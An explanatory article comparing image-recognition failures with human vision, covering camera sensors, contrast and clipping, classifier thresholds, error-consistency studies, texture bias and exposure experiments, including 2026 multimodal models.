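# How image-recognition systems fail differently from human vision

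## How cameras and recognition models turn light into labels

Image recognition is the use of a computer program to name what a photograph, video frame or medical scan shows. Most such programs are now neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic whose settings come from training on labelled examples. A recognition model is a trained network of this kind. A classifier is a recognition model that only names what an image shows, while a detector also gives the position of each object, usually as a box around it. Carmakers use detectors for automatic emergency braking, which brakes a vehicle when its software predicts a collision. Hospitals use recognition models to help read mammograms, and some schools run them on security cameras to look for guns.

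Image-recognition models sometimes fail on images that people recognize easily, though they can also get images right that people get wrong. The usual explanation for their errors is poor lighting, low contrast or a crowded image. Judging that explanation requires knowing how a system gets from the scene to the label, because an overexposed sensor, a badly trained model or a badly chosen cut-off can all produce the same wrong answer.

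### From the scene to pixel values

A camera behind a car's windscreen captures a single frame of a pedestrian at the kerb. Light from the sky or the headlamps falls on her coat, which reflects part of it. The light arriving on a surface is its illuminance, measured in lux. The camera records luminance, the light leaving the surface towards the viewer, measured in candelas per square metre (cd/m²).

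The lens focuses light onto a sensor, a grid of millions of light-sensitive cells. During the exposure, typically some thousandths of a second, each cell builds up charge in proportion to the photons that reach it, and the electronics convert that charge into a number. Each cell sits behind a red, green or blue filter, so the raw output holds only one colour at each position. An image signal processor fills in the missing colours, suppresses noise and adjusts the brightness. The result is an ordinary colour image with three numbers per pixel, commonly between 0 and 255.

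Much of this processing is meant to make images look good to people, but *ISP4ML* (2019) notes that in driver assistance, often nobody views them. *Raw or Cooked?* (2023) adds that the processor is generally not optimised for recognition and could even introduce details that mislead the network. Removing the processing did not help in that paper's experiments, where a detector performed poorly on untreated raw data.

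### From pixel values to a decision

The recognition model receives only this grid of numbers. Its early layers apply filters, small sets of weights that slide across the image, multiply the pixel values beneath them and add up the results. A filter with the two weights −1 and +1 picks out vertical edges, giving 160 for side-by-side pixels with the values 40 and 200 but 0 for two pixels of 200. Later layers combine such results into more complex features. Harvard Medicine's *The Limits of Computer Vision, and of Our Own* recounts that programmers once designed the features by hand, for instance by having a program look for circles to find cars. Training now sets the weights. The program repeatedly labels training images, compares its answers with the correct ones and shifts each weight slightly to reduce the error.

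The last layer produces a score for each label. Many classifiers rescale the scores to add up to 1, which makes them look like probabilities, but labels that score 0.9 may not be right nine times in ten. An engineer chooses a threshold, and the system acts when a score is above it.

Suppose that a detector gives five real pedestrians the scores 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.35, and gives five other things (a poster, a post, some shadows) the scores 0.70, 0.40, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05. These numbers are invented, but the pattern is general:

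| Threshold | Pedestrians missed | False alarms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.75 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.30 | 0 | 2 |

Lowering the threshold reduces misses but causes more false alarms, and raising it does the opposite. Only a model that separates the two groups of scores more cleanly can reduce both. A miss rate therefore means little without the false-alarm rate at the same threshold. The choice is even harder when targets are rare. A system that examines a million frames a day and errs on one harmless frame in 100,000 will raise about ten false alarms daily, even when there are no targets to find.

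### Contrast

Contrast is the difference in brightness between an object and its surroundings, relative to the surroundings:

contrast = (object luminance − background luminance) / background luminance

Road-lighting engineers use this formula, and the Federal Highway Administration's *Informational Report on Lighting Design for Midblock Crosswalks* (2008) sets it out for pedestrians. The value is positive when the object is brighter than its background and negative when it is darker, down to −1 for a perfectly black silhouette. The agency's *Enhanced Night Visibility Series* (2005) measured eight types of object under eleven headlamp and vision-enhancement systems, and found that this value correlated better with drivers' performance than the other measures it calculated. The study tested human drivers, so recognition models need separate tests.

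The luminance of a matt surface equals the share of light it reflects times the illuminance, divided by pi.

A white lorry can be almost as bright as the daytime sky behind it. *ISETHDR* (Liu, Shah and Wandell, 2024), a simulation of driving scenes and cameras, puts the daytime sky at about 3,000 cd/m². If the lorry's side receives 12,000 lux and reflects 75% of the light, its luminance is 0.75 × 12,000 / π, or about 2,865 cd/m². Its contrast with the sky is then (2,865 − 3,000) / 3,000 = −0.045, which means it is less than 5% darker. Against dark trees at 300 cd/m², the same lorry would have a contrast of about +8.6.

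Black clothing reflects roughly 2–5% of the light that falls on it and white clothing 60–80%, according to Visual Expert's *Determining Visibility*, a consultant's guide. If headlamps on an unlit road deliver 10 lux to a dark coat that reflects 4%, the coat's luminance is about 0.127 cd/m². If the road surface behind it is at 0.10 cd/m², the coat's contrast with the road is +0.27. A white coat that reflects 70% would have a contrast of about +21.

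The dark coat has six times the lorry's relative contrast, but it differs from its background by less than 0.03 cd/m², compared with 135 for the lorry. That small difference is hard to detect because a sensor has to count photons. Liu and colleagues calculate that in scenes of 1 to 10 cd/m², a camera with small pixels and a 16-millisecond exposure collects only a few dozen photons per pixel. The road here has a luminance of 0.1 cd/m² and the coat about 0.125, so a road pixel might collect 3 photons on average and a coat pixel 3.8. Photons arrive at random, and the count varies by about the square root of its average, here nearly 2, so no single pixel can distinguish the coat from the road. Summed over a thousand pixels, the counts are 3,000 and 3,800, with random variation of only about 60. The coat's broad outline can therefore be visible even when its folds and buttons are not. The sensor's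 electronics also add noise. *Characterisation of CMOS Image Sensor Performance in Low Light Automotive Applications* (Gilroy, O'Dwyer and Bortoleto, 2020) warns that this noise can become the dominant factor in the image in low light.

### Dynamic range and clipping

Dynamic range is the ratio between the brightest and the darkest light that a camera can record in one picture. Once a cell is full, more light doesn't change its reading, which is called clipping or saturation. If the cells fill at 2,800 cd/m², the sky at 3,000 and the lorry at 2,865 both come out as 255. The contrast of −0.045 in the scene becomes zero in the file, and the edge filter described above returns 0 along the whole side of the lorry. Detail can also be lost at the dark end. If the 255 steps divide the range from 0 to 2,800 cd/m² evenly, each covers about 11 cd/m², so a coat at 0.127 and a road at 0.10 both come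 out as 0.

A longer exposure captures more detail in dark areas but loses detail in bright ones. Cameras used for night driving need both, since headlamps and street lights can be 100,000 times as bright as the dark areas near them. Liu and colleagues took night pictures with a phone camera and compared them with simulated ones at exposures from 5 to 40 milliseconds. A cyclist and a motorcyclist became easier to see as the exposure grew, but at the longest setting, glare from headlamps behind them covered a significant part of both. Some of that glare was flare, which occurs when dust, scratches and the edges of the aperture scatter light inside the lens and brighten parts of the picture where the scene was dark.

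High-dynamic-range (HDR) cameras reduce the problem by combining several exposures, or by giving each pixel two light detectors of different sizes. Liu and colleagues simulated a design in which the small detector is 100 times less sensitive than the large one. In a tunnel scene, the large detector saturated at the bright opening, but the combined image kept its contrast throughout.

The best car sensors listed in *Emergent Visual Sensors for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) have a dynamic range of 120 decibels, or a million to one. That is more than enough for a typical headlamp scene, but the same survey reports degraded images at night, in bright reflections from vehicles or the road on sunny days, and in fog, rain and snow. Although a wide range makes clipping rarer, it cannot make up for how little light a dark coat reflects, or restore contrast lost when fog scatters light before it reaches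 the lens.

### Sensor failure and model failure

A sensor failure occurs when information about an object is missing from the image or hidden by noise or glare. If the pixels for a lorry and the sky behind it all have the value 255, neither a model nor a person looking at the recorded frame could find the edge between them. In a model failure, the image contains the information but the model processes it incorrectly, and a person looking at the same frame would usually see the object at once.

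One way to tell capture faults from model faults is to change the camera and leave the model alone. In a test described in *Security of the Image Processing Pipeline for Camera-based Sensing in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), researchers put a real stop sign 10 metres from a camera and shone a commercial rangefinder's laser into the lens from just below the sign. The detector missed the sign with HDR switched off but found it with HDR on. *High Dynamic Range Modulo Imaging for Robust Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports a similar gain from a different kind of sensor, again without retraining the detector. In both cases much of the fault lay in the capture. In the laser test, the detector also reported a building as a train, but only while the laser was blinding the camera. This error is harder to place, because the laser corrupted the image at the sensor but the model gave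 that image a definite, wrong label.

Some failures come from the model rather than the image, so a better camera would not prevent them. Harvard Medicine describes an early system for finding pneumonia on chest X-rays, trained on images from an emergency department and an outpatient clinic. It seemed accurate until researchers found that it was picking up the marker that emergency technicians used to label the left side of the image. Pneumonia was more common in the emergency department, so the marker was correlated with the right answer. A feature that accompanies the right answer in the training images without being the reason for it is called a shortcut.

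### Image properties and training data

Several image properties besides brightness can cause recognition errors. Spatial frequency describes how fine the detail is. A person's outline is low-frequency detail, while the weave of her coat is high-frequency. Noise and blur tend to destroy fine detail first, so a model that depends on it may fail even when the outline is still clear. Texture is a repeating surface pattern, such as fur, brick or leaves. Some models rely on texture more than shape, which is called texture bias. Image density is how much of the picture is material that can hide an object, such as clutter in a street scene or glandular tissue in a mammogram. Glandular tissue can hide tumours because both appear white.

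Training data matter as much as any of these. A model's weights reflect the images its developers collected, and an image unlike those is called out-of-distribution. Examples include a night scene for a model trained on daylight, or a familiar object in a strange setting. Harvard Medicine shows a picture of a giant chair that three models labelled a guillotine, a turnstile and a forklift. Patients can also differ from those in the training set, which is why the radiologist Michael Lu, quoted in the same article, wants models tested on entirely separate populations.

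Problems caused by lighting and by training are easy to confuse. Fog, for example, removes contrast from the image, and it may also have been rare in the training set. More foggy training images would help with the second problem but do little for the first. Knowing that a model does worse in fog is not enough to determine which problem is responsible.

### How the eye differs, and how people fail

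The eye adapts to the prevailing light and responds mainly to relative differences in brightness. The Federal Highway Administration gives the example of the full moon, which has the same measured luminance day and night but looks far brighter against a dark sky. A conventional camera also adjusts to the light, but it sets one exposure for the whole frame, while different parts of the retina can adapt separately. Human vision is sharp only at the centre of the gaze, and people build up a scene from several glances a second, noticing what changes between them. A model that processes each frame separately has no information about these changes, though many vehicle systems track objects from frame to frame.

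People also draw on context. A driver who sees the glow of headlamps on a guardrail at night expects a car around the bend. *Provident Vehicle Detection at Night for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (Ewecker, Asan and colleagues, 2021) cites an earlier test in which people detected oncoming cars about 1.7 seconds sooner on average than a camera system then in production. At 100 km/h, a car travels 47 metres in that time. The gap comes more from the task than from the cameras, because detectors of that kind look for vehicles with visible outlines, and a glow has none. Ewecker and colleagues built a system to detect the glow itself, which let a test car adjust its high beams before the other vehicle came into view.

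Human vision also fails, as a well-known study of radiologists showed. Jeremy Wolfe of Harvard Medical School and colleagues asked radiologists to search five sets of lung scans for nodules, small growths that may be cancerous. They had pasted a picture of a gorilla, about 48 times the size of an average nodule, into the last set. Eighty-three percent of the radiologists missed it, though eye tracking showed that more than half of those had looked straight at it. Psychologists call this inattentional blindness, the failure to notice a fully visible but unexpected object while paying attention to something else.

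The percentage represents 20 radiologists out of only 24. Hults, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Inattentional blindness in medicine*, also note that the study did not specify exactly which answers counted as noticing. Radiologists can miss abnormalities in the same way. In a later study in their review, 33 of 50 radiologists searching chest scans for lung nodules failed to report a large breast mass. The effect also occurs in driving tasks. *The Dynamic and Fragile Nature of Eyewitness Memory Formation* describes an experiment in which people saw photographs of roads for 1.5 seconds and judged whether each was safe to drive on. One in ten did not report a child running towards the road, and more than half missed an adult or a child standing close to it.

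Lighting and contrast cannot explain these misses, because the radiologists' eyes had often landed on the gorilla. A nodule detector would probably not report the gorilla either, but because it has no "gorilla" label; its filters would process that part of the scan like any other. To find out whether people and models fail on the same pictures, researchers have to give both the same images and the same list of answers, then compare their errors image by image. They can do this with a score called error consistency.

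## Object recognition as contrast falls and noise rises

Researchers began comparing people and networks on degraded pictures soon after networks had caught up with people on clean ones. In *Comparing deep neural networks against humans*, Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues (2017) had students at the University of Tübingen sort photographs into 16 everyday categories, such as dog, car, chair and bottle. They gave the same task to three well-known networks of the time, AlexNet, GoogLeNet and VGG-16, which had all learned from ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million labelled photographs, almost all at full contrast.

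The students saw each picture for 200 milliseconds. A patch of random noise then replaced it, and they had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 categories, so random guessing would score 6.25%. The short view makes the comparison fairer because these networks pass an image through their layers once, while the brain also sends signals back to earlier stages if it has time. A longer look might raise the human scores. Each experiment had only three to five participants, including one of the authors in all but one experiment, but together they made 39,680 judgements.

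### Faded and noisy pictures

The researchers degraded the photographs in four ways. Removing the colour, the mildest of these, lowered the networks' accuracy by 4.8 percentage points on average. The students' accuracy fell by 1.9 points, too little to be a reliable effect.

Lowering the contrast fades the whole picture towards grey. At full contrast, the students, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet all got between 91% and 94% right, and AlexNet got 84%. As the pictures faded, AlexNet and GoogLeNet lost accuracy faster than the students did, while VGG-16 lost it at about the same rate as the students. At 1% contrast, the students and the other two networks were only guessing, but VGG-16 still named 17.5% of the pictures correctly. The paper's abstract describes people as more robust to low contrast, which is true only in comparison with AlexNet and GoogLeNet.

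Noise made a much bigger difference. The researchers added a random amount to the brightness of every pixel, and the "width" of the noise set how large those amounts could be, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. Starting scores were lower than in the contrast experiment, so the fall matters more here than the level:

| Observer | Correct without noise | Correct at noise width 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
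| Students | 80.5% | 75.1% |
| VGG-16 | 89.9% | 44.0% |
| GoogLeNet | 81.7% | 34.0% |
| AlexNet | 70.0% | 19.3% |

The students' accuracy fell by about 5 percentage points, while every network's fell by more than 45. The students dropped to about 46% correct at a noise width of 0.35. The networks dropped to that level at widths between 0.06 and 0.10, so the students tolerated roughly four to six times as much noise.

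Each network also came to favour one category as its answer. At a noise width of 0.35, AlexNet labelled 92% of all the pictures "bottle" and GoogLeNet 86%, while VGG-16 chose "dog" for 62.5%. These preferences did not match how common the categories were in the training set, so the networks were not simply guessing the most common one. The students still spread their answers across the categories. Geirhos and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that a network may process the noise as part of the object's surface, whereas people see it as a layer in front of the object.

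The students also did better than the networks on the fourth kind of damage, called an eidolon distortion, which warps a picture until it resembles something glimpsed at the edge of vision. At medium strength, the students got 75.3% right and the networks averaged 38.3%. Hardly anyone has had practice at reading such pictures, so this result makes it less likely that people do better simply because they have had years of practice with rain, snow and dim light.

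### How a faint edge can disappear inside a network

After a filter has added up its weighted pixel values, the network usually subtracts a fixed threshold, learned in training, and sets any negative result to zero. Suppose an edge with a contrast of 0.8 meets a filter with a threshold of 0.3. The filter passes on 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. If the contrast halves, it passes on 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1, so a 50% loss of contrast becomes an 80% loss in the filter's output. Below a contrast of 0.3, the filter passes on nothing. A threshold that suits the full-contrast pictures in the training set can therefore be too high for a faded one.

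The human visual system avoids much of this through contrast gain control, in which nerve cells respond to the contrast of an edge relative to the average contrast around it. A simple version divides the one by the other, with a small constant added below the line:

response = edge contrast / (average local contrast + constant)

With an average of 0.4 and a constant of 0.1, the response to the edge of 0.8 is 0.8 / (0.4 + 0.1) = 1.6. Halving every contrast in the picture also halves the average, so the response becomes 0.4 / (0.2 + 0.1), or about 1.33. This is a drop of a sixth instead of four-fifths.

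Many networks contain normalisation layers that do something similar, but how much they help depends on whether they use statistics from the current image or from training. Layer normalisation, common in networks called vision transformers, divides the values by their spread in the current image. When the contrast halves, the spread halves too, and the two changes largely cancel. Batch normalisation, common in convolutional networks (those built from sliding filters), uses averages stored during training once the network is in service, so it treats a faded picture the same way as a bright one and does not restore the contrast.

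The three networks from the 2017 study do not fit this account neatly. VGG-16 performed best at low contrast, although it lacks the layers that AlexNet and GoogLeNet use to scale down each filter's response according to the activity of other filters at the same spot. Thresholds are a plausible reason for a network to fail on faded pictures, but something else must explain the differences among these three.

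Rescaling contrast does little against noise, because it amplifies the noise along with the object's contrast. The experiments separated low contrast from noise by reducing the contrast of clean digital images. A car camera's images at night have both problems at once, as with the dark coat on the unlit road.

### Error consistency

Two observers can have the same accuracy and still fail on different pictures. The 2017 experiments gave a first hint of this. When the researchers chose noise levels at which people and networks had equal accuracy, both sides confused similar categories in the easy conditions but quite different ones in the hard conditions. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced the error consistency score, which they write as κ (kappa). Two observers agree on a picture if both get it right or both get it wrong, whatever labels they choose. Two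 accurate observers will agree often by luck alone, so the score subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

expected agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two observers' accuracies. Suppose each gets 90 out of 100 pictures right. Their expected agreement by chance is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If they actually agree on 86 pictures, κ is (0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.22. Each got ten pictures wrong, and three of those pictures were the same, compared with one expected by chance. If all ten were the same, κ would be 1. If none were, the observers would still agree on 80 pictures, but κ would be −0.11.

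Two observers with different accuracies cannot share all their errors, which limits how high κ can be. If one gets 90% of the pictures right and the other 60%, they must disagree on at least 30 in every 100, and κ cannot rise above 0.29. A low score can therefore reflect a gap in accuracy as well as a different way of seeing.

Geirhos and colleagues applied the score to sixteen convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. Some of the test pictures combined the shape of one object with the surface of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. On these pictures, pairs of people averaged a κ of 0.331. The average κ between a network and a person was 0.068 for ResNet-50, a standard network, and 0.080 for AlexNet, which was by then eight years old. CORnet-S, a network modelled on the primate brain and given feedback connections, had a κ of 0.066 with people and 0.711 with ResNet-50, so its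 errors were very similar to those of an ordinary network.

That matters to an engineer who adds a second network to check the first, because the second helps little if both miss the same objects. The low scores are weaker as evidence about human vision. The networks were less accurate than people on the unusual pictures, for instance 54% against 75% on black silhouettes, which limits how high κ could go. The main comparisons also did not test reduced contrast or added noise.

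### What larger training sets changed

*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) compared 90 people with 52 models on 17 sets of altered pictures, including faded and noisy ones. The best models matched or beat people's accuracy on most of the sets, though people saw each picture for only 200 milliseconds.

The size of the training set made the biggest difference. Models had usually been trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million pictures, but the stronger ones were trained on 14 million to 940 million. Larger collections also contain more kinds of picture, which makes it harder to isolate the effect of size. CLIP, one of the best models, learned from 400 million captioned images from the web, and Geirhos and colleagues note that these probably included grey and low-contrast images. Such images may not have been out-of-distribution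 for CLIP.

Altering the training pictures also helped. Three networks from the SimCLR family did unusually well on noise and low contrast, although they were trained only on ImageNet. Their developers had randomly cropped, recoloured and blurred the pictures during training. Ordinary networks improved in the same way when the researchers trained them on pictures altered like this. The alterations did not include noise, so a network can become more robust to a kind of damage that was absent from its training. The improvement in ordinary networks also weakens the idea that the networks of 2017 failed because of their basic design.

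More accurate models did not always make more human-like errors. On five of the 17 sets, including sketches, silhouettes and blurred pictures, the more accurate models had higher error consistency (κ) with people. On the other twelve, which included low contrast and noise, a model's robustness made no difference to κ, and a large gap remained. The best models were at least as accurate as people on those twelve sets, so lower accuracy cannot explain the gap.

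In *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness*, Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann (2022) compared 146 children aged 4 to 15 and nine adults with five networks trained on between 1.3 million and 3.6 billion pictures. In the noise experiment, they randomly changed as many as 35% of the pixels to black or white (salt-and-pepper noise). A six-year-old and an adult tended to fail on the same pictures, while the networks tended to fail on others. Agreement in errors beyond chance (κ) averaged 0.361 between people of different age groups and 0.127 between networks and people. People's errors became more alike as the noise grew.

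The children's results also answer the argument about practice better. Children of four to six already outperformed the networks that had learned only from ImageNet. Huber and colleagues deliberately overestimated how many pictures the older children had seen by counting every eye movement since birth as a new one. By that count, a child of 13 to 15 has seen about 779 million pictures. The network that came closest to that age group's accuracy on the harder pictures had processed 7.2 billion, counting repeats. However, the researchers chose pictures that at least two adults had recognised in earlier experiments, which favours people, and only three adults took part in the noise experiment.

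The five networks in this study did not make the same mistakes as one another either. Their average κ with one another was at most 0.18 at every noise level, far below the value of about 0.7 seen in 2020. Differences in training data are a likely reason. In 2020 every network had learned from ImageNet, and networks that learn from the same pictures can pick up the same shortcuts. Geirhos and colleagues tested this in their 2021 paper and found that two networks of the same design trained on different pictures had less in common than two networks of different designs trained on the same pictures. A backup network is therefore more likely to catch the first one's mistakes if it was trained on different data.

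### Which pictures each side finds hard

People and networks differ even on undistorted photographs. In *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors*, Liu, Wei and colleagues (2025) used human annotators' labels to train thirteen classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, then tested them on 10,000 other pictures. The classifiers got between 84.5% and 90.0% right, and three sets of human labels were between 81.9% and 82.8% correct. Although the classifiers had learned from labels containing human mistakes, their errors were much more like one another's than like people's.

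The researchers then ranked the pictures by difficulty, based on how confident the classifiers were. From the hardest pictures to the easiest, the classifiers' accuracy rose with a slope of 1.00, while people's accuracy rose with a slope of only 0.11. So a picture that was hard for the classifiers was often no harder than usual for people, who did better than the classifiers where classifier confidence was lowest. But pictures that took people longest to label, or on which they disagreed most, were hard for the classifiers as well.

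This suggests dividing the work so that people handle the pictures a classifier labels with low confidence. Liu and colleagues report that a simple team of this general kind, which combined one person's labels with one classifier's, outperformed people alone, classifiers alone and pairs of classifiers. However, the human scores come from paid online annotators, and their 82% accuracy on ordinary photographs reflects their care as much as their eyesight. Such a team also wouldn't help a self-driving car, which has to brake before a person could look at the image.

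### Distortions graded by human difficulty

Averaging over all levels of damage can hide a lot. A little blur and a little noise may have the same position on their own scales and very different effects on people, and at the top of each scale nobody can recognise anything. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, went back to the human data of 2021 and put 65 distortion conditions on one scale, according to how hard people found them. They first convert each accuracy a into ln(a / (1 − a)), which stretches out the differences near 100%. The score for a condition is then:

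difficulty score = (average for distorted pictures − average for undistorted pictures) / standard deviation for undistorted pictures

On undistorted pictures, the converted accuracies averaged 2.14 (about 89% correct), with a standard deviation of 0.28. If people get half the pictures right in some condition, the converted accuracy is 0 and the score is (0 − 2.14) / 0.28 = −7.6. At 80% correct, the score is about −2.7.

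The conditions fell into four groups: little or no effect, moderate, severe, and so extreme that people were guessing. Xu and colleagues left the last group out when they ranked the models, because people who are guessing share no behaviour to compare a model with. For the moderate and severe groups, they measured error consistency and misclassification agreement, which is whether two observers who both get a picture wrong choose the same wrong label. They divided each model's score with people by people's score with one another, so 1 would mean that a model was as close to people as people are to each other.

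The study covered 31 models of three types: convolutional networks, vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and relate every patch to the others, and vision-language models, which learn from pictures together with text. The vision-language models, versions of CLIP and a similar model called BLIP, were the most consistently human-like, though no model came near a ratio of 1. Under moderate damage, convolutional networks made more human-like errors than vision transformers did. Under severe damage, vision transformers made more human-like errors than convolutional networks and matched the vision-language models. The paper's introduction swaps the moderate and severe results, but the abstract and statistical tests agree with the order given here.

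The vision-language models' lead may come from the text, from their much larger training sets, or from both. The 2021 experiments suggest that the size of the training set alone doesn't explain it. Noisy Student, which learned from 300 million pictures compared with CLIP's 400 million, was far more accurate than people, but its error consistency with them was poor. Training on captions was not enough by itself either, since a ResNet-50 trained in CLIP's way did badly on altered pictures. Because Xu and colleagues reused the 2021 data, which had only four people in each condition, their ranking rests on one set of human observers and needs repeating with others.

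The graded scale also shows that contrast and noise affect the models differently. Convolutional networks had an error consistency with people close to zero under severe noise, but were still comparable to the other types of model under severely reduced contrast. At 5% contrast, people agreed unusually well about which pictures they could recognise, but hardly agreed at all in their wrong answers for the rest. A very faint picture seems to be either legible to most people or illegible to most, and those who can't make it out guess different things.

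### Coarse and fine detail

Two of the distortions remove some of the spatial frequencies in a picture. A low-pass filter removes fine detail and keeps broad shapes, so the picture looks blurred. A high-pass filter does the opposite and leaves something like a faint drawing of the edges. In the 2021 experiments, people did better than the models on low-pass pictures, but the best models were more accurate than people on high-pass ones.

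Xu and colleagues found that types of model differed most on severely blurred pictures. Convolutional networks made errors that had almost nothing in common with people's, whereas vision-language models had exceptionally high error consistency with people. Convolutional networks tend to rely on texture (see the next section), and blur removes texture first. This reliance may also be one reason the networks of 2017 did so badly with noise.

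Tests with filtered images show only what an observer can do with the detail that remains. A person looking at a complete photograph may also use fine detail, and a network may fail on a blurred picture because it never saw one in training.

### Multimodal models in 2026

The multimodal models of 2026, which answer questions about images in writing, are far more capable than CLIP, from 2021. Noise now barely lowers many of these models' scores. *Geometric Parrots* (2026) tested models on spatial and physical reasoning about images. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 64.1% on clean pictures and 64.0% at the highest noise level, while GPT-5.6 Sol went from 50.8% to 49.8%. Claude Opus 5 had the largest drop of ten models, from 62.4% to 56.2%. The networks of 2017 lost more than 45 points, but they were naming objects. Because the tasks differ, the two sets of figures show a broad change but can't be used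 to measure improvement.

Low contrast may now be a greater problem than noise, at least for charts. *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?* (2026) tests models that describe scientific figures, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Noise had a negligible effect on the quality of their descriptions, while low contrast lowered scores by 4 to 7 points and rotating the figure lowered them by 19.4 points on average. GPT-5.2, the best model, scored 91.6 on undamaged figures. Both sets of tests measure how far a model falls below its own score on clean pictures, not whether it fails on the same pictures as people.

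There is some evidence that models and people still differ on undamaged scenes. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors* (2026) reports that multimodal models make fewer errors of every type than earlier models when they describe a scene, but sometimes seem to rely on different parts of the picture than people do.

A model that often failed on poor images would be less dangerous if it could predict how badly it would do. *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (2026) describes a test in which models saw examples of blurred, noisy, compressed or partly covered images and predicted how much accuracy they would lose. Most of the open-weight models overestimated their loss, and many predicted that they would get nothing right. For nearly every model, the average loss of the other models was a more accurate forecast than its own. The forecasts from GPT-6.1 Terra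 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 were only 2 and 3 points further from the true loss than this baseline, while those from the open-weight models were an average of 15 points further.

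## Which image properties cause the most errors

Researchers can fade or blur photographs on purpose to measure how much the damage lowers a model's accuracy, but they can't tell from this how many of its everyday errors come from poor pictures, because models also make mistakes on bright, sharp photographs. To test the common claim that lighting, contrast and image density cause most errors, researchers have to compare those properties with texture, colour, background, pose (which way the object faces) and occlusion (when something else covers part of the object).

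### Lighting and exposure

Most tests of lighting brighten or darken existing photographs on a computer. Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2025), in *SNAP*, changed the lighting and the camera settings instead. They photographed 100 arrangements of everyday objects, such as five different water bottles, on a table lit by two LED panels in a blacked-out room. The light was either 1,000 lux (roughly an overcast day) or 10 lux (roughly twilight). At each level they tried every combination of 18 shutter speeds, seven sensitivity settings and five apertures. They threw away pictures that were more than 95% pure black or pure white, which left 37,558 photographs.

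Photographers measure exposure in stops. Each stop doubles or halves the light the sensor collects, so a picture five stops too dark received 1/32 of the light it needed. Kotseruba and Tsotsos tested 23 classifiers, 16 detectors and 13 vision-language models across the whole range of exposures. The classifiers named the objects, the detectors located them, and the vision-language models answered questions about what the objects were and how many there were. Forty-three people answered the same questions about 8,600 of the pictures, seeing each one for 200 milliseconds.

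Exposure had a large effect on accuracy. The classifiers did best within two stops of the ideal exposure, where eight of the ten best matched or beat their ImageNet scores. Over all exposures, only two of the 23 classifiers roughly matched their ImageNet scores, and the others fell short by 10% to 50%. Classifiers lost more accuracy on dark pictures than on overexposed ones, while detectors did worse on overexposed ones.

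The vision-language models and the people compared as follows:

| Observer | Correct over all exposures | Correct at the best exposure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People | 66% | 89% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 77% | 80% |
| DeepSeek-VL-7B | 74% | 78% |
| VILA1.5-7B | 68% | 77% |

These three models had higher averages than people because the test included many nearly black pictures. People could only guess when a picture was more than about three stops too dark, but they stayed accurate on overexposed pictures and beat nearly all the models there. People could have ranked first on a test with fewer dark pictures. The type of question also matters. Four models beat people's best score of 98.3% when the task was to pick the kind of object from a list, so people's lead at good exposures comes from the other questions, which included counting.

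Some of the nearly black pictures still contained enough information to identify the objects. One large classifier, trained on two billion images from the web, correctly named over 70% of the objects even when the pictures were almost entirely black or white. Although a person would have attributed a weaker classifier's failures on the same pictures to the camera, they were at least partly due to the model.

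Training data probably explain much of the gap between classifiers. Kotseruba and Tsotsos examined the camera settings recorded in 13 popular image collections and found that people had taken 50–80% of the photographs in automatic mode, mostly in good light. Badly exposed pictures are therefore unlike the pictures many models were trained on. The large classifier's training collection had more varied exposures than most.

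The models also made errors that neither darkness nor glare can explain. Different camera settings can give the same exposure, for instance if a photographer halves the exposure time and doubles the sensitivity. The resulting pictures look almost identical, but even the five best classifiers were inconsistent on nearly 10% of such groups. Kotseruba and Tsotsos counted a group as inconsistent if the standard deviation of the scores was larger than their mean. When each picture scores 1 if the model is right and 0 if it is wrong, this happens only if the model gets fewer than half of the pictures right. A group with seven right answers out of ten therefore does not count, so the share of groups with changing answers is probably higher than 10%.

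The objects in SNAP stood in ordinary poses on a plain grey cloth, with little clutter or occlusion. This isolates the effect of exposure, but the test cannot show how exposure compares with pose, background, clutter or occlusion as a cause of errors. All the photographs also came from one camera model.

### Texture against shape

For several years, the best-known explanation of machine errors had nothing to do with picture quality. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, argued that convolutional networks recognise objects by their surfaces, while people recognise them by their shapes. Their evidence was the cue-conflict test, in which a cue is any property of a picture that helps to identify the object. They used style transfer, a technique that repaints one picture with the surface of another, to make 1,280 pictures such as a cat's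 outline filled with elephant skin. An observer who answers "cat" has followed the shape, and one who answers "elephant" has followed the texture. The score leaves out every answer that matches neither:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

People's shape bias was 95.9%, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. The four networks date from 2012 to 2015, so these figures are outdated, but they shaped much of the later research.

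The networks had little need to learn outlines. The researchers tested a network that could examine only patches of 9 by 9 pixels, far too small to contain most objects' outlines. The correct label was still among its top five guesses for 70.0% of ImageNet pictures. Then they repainted the ImageNet pictures in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, which made texture useless as a clue, and trained a new ResNet-50 on them. Its shape bias rose to 81%. It also handled almost every kind of distortion they tried better than the ordinary version did, though not blur. So the texture bias came from the training pictures and was not built into this type of network.

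Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) criticize the test itself in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, pointing out that many of the pictures are hard for anyone to interpret. In one, a keyboard covered in elephant skin no longer looks like a keyboard. They asked 88 people to identify the shapes and textures, and measured their agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. The score was 0.73 for shapes but only 0.29 for textures.

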